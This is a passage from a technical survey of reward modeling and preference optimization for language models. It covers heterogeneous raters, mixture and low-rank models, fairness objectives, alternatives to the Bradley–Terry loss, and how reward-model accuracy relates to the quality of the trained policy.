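*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If half the raters have the weights $w$ and the other half have the opposite weights $-w$, the raters split evenly on every pair of answers, because $\tfrac12\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\sigma(-z) = \tfrac12$ for any reward gap $z$ between the two answers. With only one vote per rater, we therefore can't tell how strong the two groups' preferences are, or whether the groups exist.

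A second vote on a *different* pair can help. In a split population, someone who picks the long answer to one prompt will usually pick the long answer to the next, whereas indifferent people's votes are unrelated. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two pairwise votes per rater identify the full distribution of rater types. They credit this result to Chidambaram and colleagues for raters with logistic noise and to Ge and colleagues for raters without noise. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that one pairwise vote per rater is too few, although their abstract suggests that any finite number is.

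Two votes are enough only because the shared features connect a rater's choices on different prompts. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop that assumption. They want to rank chatbots by average utility, and a user's preferences on one task may say nothing about the next. The user then has to compare the same two chatbots on the same task several times. If the first chatbot wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons, one of their estimates of the user's utility gap is

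$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

with $H_0 = 0$. The obvious estimate, $\log\frac{W}{d-W}$, is infinite whenever one chatbot wins every time. If the first chatbot wins with probability $p$, the new estimate averages

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

which is the first $d$ terms of a series for the true gap, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

In the earlier example, a fifth of people choose B 90% of the time and the rest choose A 60% of the time. The votes split evenly, although B is better by 0.115 on average. With one or two votes per person, this estimate averages zero. It averages 0.008 with three votes, 0.079 with ten and 0.107 with twenty. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated votes needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two chatbots, and that no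 method can improve on this rate. Real data falls well short of the number needed. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user across all tasks.

Alternatively, raters can pick the best of three answers. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, with length scores of −1, 0 and 1. Raters who are indifferent to length choose each answer a third of the time. If half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2, the long and short answers get 44% each and the medium answer 12%. With weights of 1 and −1, the medium answer would get 24%, so its share also depends on how strong the preferences are.

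Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which shows that one such choice per rater can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires enough raters, answers whose features vary in every direction, and a distribution of weights without extremely heavy tails. Raters' weights must also be independent of what the raters are shown. This assumption is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts to contractors at random, but not when users write their own prompts.

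The theorem also assumes that each individual follows Luce's rule. If people pick the medium answer because it looks like a compromise, the fit will understate how divided they are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' correlated probit model assumes normally distributed utilities instead of Luce's rule.

### Response time

A rater's speed also carries information. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of two-way choice in psychology. Evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts at a rate $v$, the rater's utility gap, and the rater chooses once the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore time. But the average time to decide is

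$$\frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

which is shorter for stronger preferences. With $b = 1$, an indifferent rater takes 1 unit of time on average. A rater who picks one answer 95% of the time takes 0.60.

Echenique and colleagues count each vote as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that is large for fast votes and close to zero for slow ones. They prove that the average of these weighted votes converges to the average utility gap, even with one vote per anonymous rater. If Pell Grant users voted in this way, the estimate would approach +1.2 and favor mentioning the grant. The limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for methods that use only votes does not apply, because this method also uses response times.

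One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate's direction was about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Both estimates were close to the target, and the problem had only two features.

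The main result assumes that all raters are equally cautious, meaning they have the same $b$. Decision time is also harder to measure for language-model answers than for payments, because a rater may spend most of the time reading. Recording response times would take little effort, but standard preference datasets don't include them.

### Mixtures of rater types

Given suitable data, a developer can fit several sets of preferences instead of one. Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, assumes that raters belong to $K$ hidden types and trains a separate policy for each. It uses *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$:

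$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the share of raters of type $k$, and $P_k$ is the probability that type $k$'s policy gives to a choice through the DPO formula. The second step updates the shares and trains each policy on all the data, with rater $i$'s choices weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.

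Suppose raters come in two equally common types. One type picks the tidier of two poems 90% of the time, and the other picks it 20% of the time. The probability that a rater belongs to the first type is 82% after one vote for the tidier poem and 99% after three such votes.

One experiment simulated users from opinion surveys in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 training users who each answered 32 questions. EM-DPO predicted preferences with an average accuracy of 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Even a version given each user's country reached only 74.0%, so there was little room for improvement. EM-DPO also produced larger reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider an advantage, but a larger gap doesn't make a prediction more accurate.

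The second experiment used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per user:

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Choices among three options helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the types were known. Identification assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and expectation-maximization can get stuck at a poor solution that depends on where it starts.

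Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the overall vote shares, without sorting raters into types. If 75% of raters prefer poem A, about 75% of the set's choices should favor A. The method needs no information about who voted. But different populations can produce the same vote shares, so the fitted reward functions may not correspond to any real groups of people.

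### A short vector for each rater

Raters may not fall into a few types. A developer could instead fit separate weights for each rater, but Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this takes at least as many varied comparisons per rater as there are features. With 4,096 features, each rater would have to make at least 4,096 comparisons.

A compromise is to give all raters the same few reward components and let each rater combine them differently:

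$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ik}\, r_k(x,y)$$

Each rater now has only $K$ unknown numbers. In the goldfish example, the components might be tidiness and humor. This is called a *low-rank* model because a table of every rater's reward for every answer would have rank at most $K$. The components are trained on everyone's votes, so the data must record which votes came from the same person. Related methods treat the rater's vector as a latent variable and infer it from a few votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, the vector or a small add-on network then adapts a shared model to the user.

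The number of votes a new user must give depends on the task. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) measures this for UserAlign, a method that queries each user when producing an answer. In one setting, its win rate was 52% with no queries, 65% after one, 85% after about five and 96% after about 21. In another, it took about 34 queries to reach 86%. Five queries may be acceptable to a new chatbot user, but 34 would be a lot.

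### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who has learned each group's reward may still want one policy for everyone. A *max-min* objective maximizes the reward of the group that does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

usually with a KL penalty. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied this to RLHF in 2024. It protects small groups that an average would outvote, but its choice depends on each group's arbitrary zero point.

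In the Pell Grant example, max-min favors leaving the grant out, as the risk-averse score did, because the lowest utility is −1 if the grant is mentioned and 0 if it isn't. Adding 20 to both of the high-income group's utilities changes nobody's votes, but it reverses the max-min choice. Low-income users are then worst off either way, with a utility of 10 if the grant is mentioned and 0 if it isn't, so max-min favors mentioning it.

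Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest *regret*, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own best policy:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k^*}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

Adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves its regret unchanged. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the example mentions the grant 10/11, or 91%, of the time, which gives both groups a regret of 0.91.

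This rule ignores group sizes, which can be a serious drawback. In the conspiracy-theory example, where 5% of users gain 30 units and everyone else loses 1, the rule would make the chatbot endorse the theory 97% of the time.

In the survey experiment, the largest regret of any group was 1.73 with a simplified version of this method, 3.18 with ordinary DPO, and 3.54 when choosing at random among the policies for different types. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues describe regret as almost halved, but the improvement over DPO in the personality experiment was only 17%.

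### How much rater information helps direct methods

DPO has no separate reward models to combine. Shirali and colleagues asked whether a direct loss could still find the policy with the highest average reward across types, minus the KL penalty. They had shown that anonymous votes are not enough for this, so they studied two richer kinds of data.

In the less demanding case, each vote comes with one other vote by the same rater. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap between two answers for type $u$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be its average over types. DPO treats the vote share as if it were $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. A Taylor expansion gives a closer approximation:

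$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical methods, can reliably estimate the variance from anonymous votes. If votes from the same rater are linked, a second network can learn the probability that one rater makes both of two given choices, and the variance can be calculated from its predictions. The linked votes can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

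The correction has limits. Working out $\sigma''$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\tfrac12 + \big(\sigma(\bar\Delta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big(1 - \mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)\,\sigma(\bar\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\bar\Delta)\big)\Big)$$

Since $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is at most $1/4$, the last factor is positive whenever the variance is below 4. In that range, the corrected formula still gives the majority's choice on a single pair the higher average reward. This may partly explain why corrections stronger than those derived from the theory worked better in their simulations.

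In the more demanding case, one rater of every type votes on every pair. Shirali and colleagues' loss then uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Because $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, the probability that a unanimous vote favors the first answer is

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u) + \prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) = \sigma\big(|\mathcal{U}|\,\bar\Delta\big)$$

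where $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of types. Unanimous votes therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model of the *average* reward, with the gap multiplied by the number of types. DPO with that multiplier is *consistent*, meaning that it finds the best policy given unlimited data.

We can treat the Pell Grant users as five equally common types, four high-income and one low-income, who vote with logistic noise. Their gaps in favor of mentioning the grant sum to $-4 + 10 = 6$, so 99.8% of unanimous votes favor mentioning it, which is the right answer. But the five types agree only about once in 190 tries, so at five votes per try, each usable example takes about 950 votes.

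Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss can also use the other 189 when there are more than three types, raters follow Bradley–Terry, and the loss depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Any consistent loss of this kind must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The difficulty is that the odds between a split vote and its mirror image, in which every type votes the other way, depend on the gaps of the types on one side minus the gaps of those on the other. The policy represents only the average gap, which doesn't determine that difference.

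Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote loss with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. They redrew the three votes on each pair until all three matched, so the experiment measures the benefit of consistency but not the loss of data from discarded votes.

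Their practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. This method is consistent and uses every vote, but the developer has to know each rater's type and train and store several models.

### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

A developer who has learned separate preferences can give each user the policy that suits them. For the goldfish poems, this could give everyone their favorite, whereas always writing A disappoints a quarter of readers. Sampling A three quarters of the time and B the rest would match the population's tastes, but 37.5% of the time readers would get the poem they like less. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling preserves variety over repeated use, which can be valuable in creative work. They also suggest showing several answers, or combining them into a statement that most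 people can accept.

Personalization has drawbacks besides requiring more votes and models. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the range of information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they cite calls to limit it. A reward fitted to one person's votes will reflect their misconceptions as well as their tastes. In the conspiracy example, personalization would stop the other 95% of users from seeing the endorsement, but the 5% would see it every time. A chatbot may also have no data on a new user, so it still needs a default policy.

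A shared policy requires a rule for combining people's preferences, and better data doesn't determine which rule to use. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first higher, since $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. That rule's ranking also depends on where each person's utility scale is set to zero. Averaging avoids this dependence, but Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They call the choice a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

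## Other training objectives compared with Bradley–Terry

Methods that separate raters change whose votes influence a reward, but most still use the logistic curve to convert utilities into vote probabilities. Other researchers have replaced the Bradley–Terry loss, and a few have compared the replacements with it on matched data.

### Is the right order enough?

Suppose a developer samples 500 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model then only has to rank the best answer first, and the sizes of the gaps make no difference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue from this that reward modeling doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. They ask instead for *order consistency*. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, then for any two answers

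$$\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) > 0$$

Raters' votes don't always match the true order of the answers. Sun and colleagues assume only that raters never do worse than chance and that they become more accurate as the true gap between two answers grows. Both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V satisfy these assumptions. If the better answer wins most of the votes on every pair, the ordering that agrees with the most votes is the true one, whatever the link function.

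The method's formal guarantee is weak, though. If raters pick the better answer at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, and the model agrees with 99.5% of their votes, the theorem guarantees the right order on only 70% of pairs. Adding the two error rates, 2.7% and 0.5%, gives a stronger guarantee of 96.8%. Real votes are much noisier than this, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

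The method splits each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser. An ordinary classifier then learns to tell winners from losers without seeing the rival answer, and its log odds $s$ serve as the score:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-s(y_l)\big)$$

If each answer has its own unconstrained score, $s$ converges to the log odds of the answer's Borda score as the number of votes grows. In the A, B, C example, the values of $s$ are 0.41, 0.73 and −1.24, so B still comes first although a majority prefers A to both B and C. The classifier does not use the logistic choice model, but it ranks answers by the same voting rule as Bradley–Terry.

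When a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap matters as well as the order. For the four goldfish votes, the classifier scores poem A at 1.10 and poem B at −1.10, a gap of 2.20, twice the Bradley–Terry gap. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy evenly split between the poems, the trained policy would write A 90% of the time, compared with 75% under Bradley–Terry.

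A developer could correct a constant factor by changing $\beta$, but other distortions can reverse a comparison between policies. In the earlier example, one policy's answers usually score −1 but sometimes 6, for an average of 0.4, while the other policy's answers always score 0. A learned reward that scores the 6-point answers as 3 keeps every answer in order, but it lowers the first policy's average to −0.2, below the other policy's 0.

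### Twelve thousand runs with simulated raters

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs, using prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning, generated the answers. Existing reward models simulated the raters, with added noise that made 5% to 38% of the votes wrong. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the simulated rater's noise-free score measured how good the picks were.

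When almost 30% of the votes were wrong, the classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry model, with both 5,000 and 40,000 votes. Their performance also fell less as more of the votes were wrong. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the votes were wrong.

This is a little surprising, because the simulated votes followed a logistic curve applied to a single reward, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Its worse results must therefore come from how well it could be fitted. Every run used fixed features from Gemma 2B and the same default training settings, so tuning might change the result. The simulation also excludes cyclic preferences and lasting disagreement between raters, so it can't show which loss handles them better.

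In the same runs, Sun and colleagues also tested the proposal to compare answers to different prompts. These comparisons gave better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality, which they arranged by taking the middle two of ten answers. When they took the best and worst of the ten instead, comparing across prompts made little difference. But the simulated raters score answers to every prompt on one common scale, which real raters may not have.

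### Regression on ratings

If raters have graded single answers, a developer can fit the score to the grade $g$ by least squares:

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - g\big)^2$$

A reward model can instead be trained by regression on raters' grades of individual answers, in which case the best fit for each answer is its average grade. Because there is no choice to model, this method needs neither a link function nor Luce's condition. The grades also fix each prompt's zero point, which Bradley–Terry leaves arbitrary. Like Bradley–Terry, the method gives each answer one number and pools the raters.

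Averaging grades takes into account how strongly users prefer an answer, whereas Bradley–Terry uses only which answer they prefer. In the Pell Grant example, suppose high-income users grade the answer without the grant 4 and the answer with it 3, while low-income users grade them 0 and 4. Both answers average 3.2, so regression scores them equally, but Bradley–Terry scores the answer without the grant 1.39 higher. Low-income users might care even more than their grades show, because a five-point scale limits how large a difference they can record.

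Most datasets contain either grades or direct comparisons, which makes a fair test difficult. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same prompts and answers, including how strongly raters preferred their choice, from $m = 1$ (slightly better) to $m = 3$ (much better). They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with several losses and tested each version on RewardBench, writing $d$ for the score gap in favor of the rater's choice:

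| Training | Loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | $(r - g)^2$ | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | 92.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | Both in turn | **93.7%** |

Plain Bradley–Terry and the version with the margin used in *Llama 2* performed worst. Scaled Bradley–Terry, which counts a strong preference as up to three votes, almost matched regression. So the deficit seems to come more from discarding the strength of preferences than from the logistic curve. Helpfulness grades and preferences also complement each other. When two answers had the same grade, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

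Scaling would help the low-income students too. If they all call mentioning the grant much better and everyone else calls it slightly worse, the fitted gap shrinks from −1.39 to −0.29. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, however, their votes might be removed before training. The researchers kept only the three most similar votes on each pair, so if four raters call an answer slightly worse and a fifth calls it much better, the fifth vote is removed. They also dropped pairs whose remaining votes were far apart or averaged about zero. Agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This makes the training data cleaner, but it means the comparison doesn't show how the losses handle disagreement.

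*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison across a pool of base models and found that regression beat Bradley–Terry by a large margin. The gap was much smaller for the stronger models, which fits the modest difference at 70 billion parameters.

### Ordinal and energy-based rewards

A reward model can also output a distribution over a fixed set of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this and fits the distributions to ordinary comparisons. If $p_w(k)$ and $p_l(k)$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected answers deserve rating $k$, the loss is

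$$L = -\log \sum_k p_w(k) \sum_{j<k} p_l(j)$$

The sum is the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher rating. For example, if the preferred answer is equally likely to deserve a 4 or a 5, and the rejected one a 3 or a 4, the sum is 75%, and the remaining 25% is the probability of a tie. In the continuous version of the model, Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every answer has Gumbel noise of the same shape.

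Like distributional preference learning, this model lets some answers' ratings vary more than others', so it can represent a cycle of preferences. Let A's rating be 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 56% of the time. But all three ratings average 5, so training a policy on the average rating would favor none of them. The model also draws each rating independently, so it would split choices evenly among a car and two identical buses, as Luce's rule does.

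The 32-billion-parameter ordinal model averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. The two started from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. On PPE-P, the benchmark that tests predictions of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, 68.3% to 63.9%. A further training step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality, but it changed the four-benchmark average by less than one point at every model size.

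Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and correct its scores afterwards. They add a small network $f(e, \rho)$, less than 3% of the reward model's size, which measures how plausible a score $\rho$ is for an answer with features $e$. To train it, they take the finished model's own score $r$, add a little noise to get $\rho_0$, and draw other scores $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_M$ from a normal distribution $q$ centered on $r$. The network learns to pick out $\rho_0$:

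$$L = -\log\frac{e^{f(e,\rho_0)}/q(\rho_0)}{\sum_{m=0}^{M} e^{f(e,\rho_m)}/q(\rho_m)}$$

The method usually scores a new answer by starting from the old score and moving to a nearby one to which the network assigns higher plausibility.

On the RMB benchmark, Lochab and Zhang's method raised accuracy from 52.1% to 58.1% on harmlessness pairs and from 48.6% to 53.0% on helpfulness pairs. When the reward model had to pick the best of several helpful answers, the gain was only 0.3 points. Lochab and Zhang say their method relaxes the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone assumptions, but the network learns from Bradley–Terry scores, so it inherits any errors those assumptions caused. They also discard the quarter of the pairs on which the old model disagreed with the rater. Some of those votes are mistakes, but others may come from people with minority tastes.

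### Judges that write before they decide

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers, then writes an assessment that ends with a verdict. Developers now usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the rater's vote and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward favors the majority. If three quarters of raters prefer poem A, a judge that picks A with probability $q$ receives an average reward of $0.75q + 0.25(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. A perfectly trained judge would therefore pick A every time, and its verdict would not show whether 75% or 99% of raters preferred A. Because the judge reads both answers together, it can represent cyclic preferences, as general preference models can. But it learns from pooled votes, so training treats the minority's preference as an error.

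Processing both answers at once does seem to help. *Robometer* (2026), which scores videos of robots at work, compared the Bradley–Terry loss with a classifier that processes both videos in one pass. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.33 with the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.66 with the classifier.

Training a model to write an assessment before its verdict has had more mixed results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to imitate raters' written reasons reached 88.1% on RewardBench, and one trained to give only the verdict reached 90.0%, both below plain Bradley–Terry. Reinforcement learning has since produced stronger judges. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several papers that found generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models, and it uses a generative reward model for that reason.

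Results on creative writing depend a lot on the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores on WritingPreferenceBench, where random guessing scores 50%. Two public scalar reward models scored 46.8% and 53.1%, three large commercial models prompted to act as judges scored 57% to 61%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before judging scored 44.7%.

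With only two verdicts to choose from, a judge can pick the right one even if its assessment is flawed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' criticisms with people's criticisms of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict with flawed criticism 26% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time. These figures may be too high, since a valid point that no person made would look like a flaw. Still, judges improved more when their reward included a bonus for matching the human criticism.

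Here is how the objectives relate to the three assumptions:

| Objective | One utility per answer | Luce's condition | Interchangeable raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner–loser classifier | Kept | Not needed | Kept |
| Regression on ratings | Kept | Not needed | Kept |
| Ordinal ratings | Replaced by a distribution | Dropped, but near-copies still count as independent | Kept |
| Energy-based correction | Inherited from the old scores | Inherited from the old scores | Kept |
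| Generative judge of pairs | Dropped | Not needed | Kept |

None of these objectives takes the rater's identity as input. A developer could add it to most of them, but would then need the richer data that personalization requires.

### Where developers still use the Bradley–Terry loss

Bradley–Terry remains the usual choice for a reward model that outputs one number. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for pairwise preferences, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still describes it as the standard. New specialized reward models also use it, such as the one for math tutoring in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). A single-number reward model scores an answer in one pass through the network, while a generative judge may write hundreds of tokens.

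Bradley–Terry's role in training large general-purpose models has shrunk. NVIDIA's unusually detailed reports provide an example. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify across many kinds of task. A second stage covers software engineering, and RLHF comes last, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. For RLHF, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative judge that reasons about two answers, grades each one and ranks them. Human comparisons still matter, because this judge and the one for Nemotron 3 Nano were both trained partly on votes from a public chatbot arena.

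Developers outside NVIDIA have made similar changes. The judge in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a model from the shopping company Shopee, gives a reward of 1 if an answer is at least as good as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. In *RRC* (2026), a generative judge ranks each answer against a set of anchor answers, and adding anchors improved the trained policy. This kind of reward depends on the choice of anchors, much as an answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with.

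Written checklists, or *rubrics*, are replacing votes on some tasks. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for using software tools is the share of required criteria the model met, minus penalties for doing things it was told not to do. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically and uses them to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 medical prompts. On 500 other prompts, that model outscored one trained with a rival method's rubrics at every checkpoint. However, the same language model graded both the training and the test, so the trained model may have learned some of that grader's quirks.

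A rubric needs no choice model, but someone has to choose its criteria, and that choice can again depend on people's preference votes. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The rubrics then reflect the same pooled preferences that a Bradley–Terry model would have learned.

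### Held-out accuracy and the trained policy

Nearly all of these comparisons measure how often a reward model picks the answer labeled correct from a pair, and a language model may have supplied that label. One of the best reward models on RewardBench beat the *HelpSteer2-Preference* model by 91.4% to 85.7% on the hardest chat questions. On the questions that people had labeled, the two models scored within about two points of each other. Nearly all of the difference came from questions that GPT-4 had labeled, and the higher-scoring model's training data included judgments by GPT-4.

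An accurate reward model doesn't determine how good the policy will be. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used its best reward model to train the same Llama model with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The Llama model initially scored 55.7 on the Arena Hard benchmark. PPO raised the score to 58.6, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, raised it to 85.0. That difference is far larger than any difference on RewardBench between the training losses the paper compared.

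A reward model's accuracy and the results of training on it sometimes move together. *SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models for AI-generated video and tried counting pairs of bad videos as ties. This made the reward model less accurate, and the video generator trained on it depicted people less faithfully.

The most direct test so far, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found the opposite. Some judges of short stories learned by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict, while others learned by imitation to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. Each judge then compared stories newly written by a policy, the policy was trained on those preferences with DPO, and a larger judge rated the results. The verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.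 On average, their policies peaked 126 Elo points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy on held-out pairs from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the more accurate version trained a worse policy. A likely reason is that the held-out pairs were stories written by people, while during policy training the judge compared stories written by a policy that kept changing.

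The larger judge that rated the policies also gave only verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have favored policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare some of the stories, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to even. Neither rating shows which stories people would rather read. One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line, a fault that tests on separate pairs of human-written stories could not have revealed.
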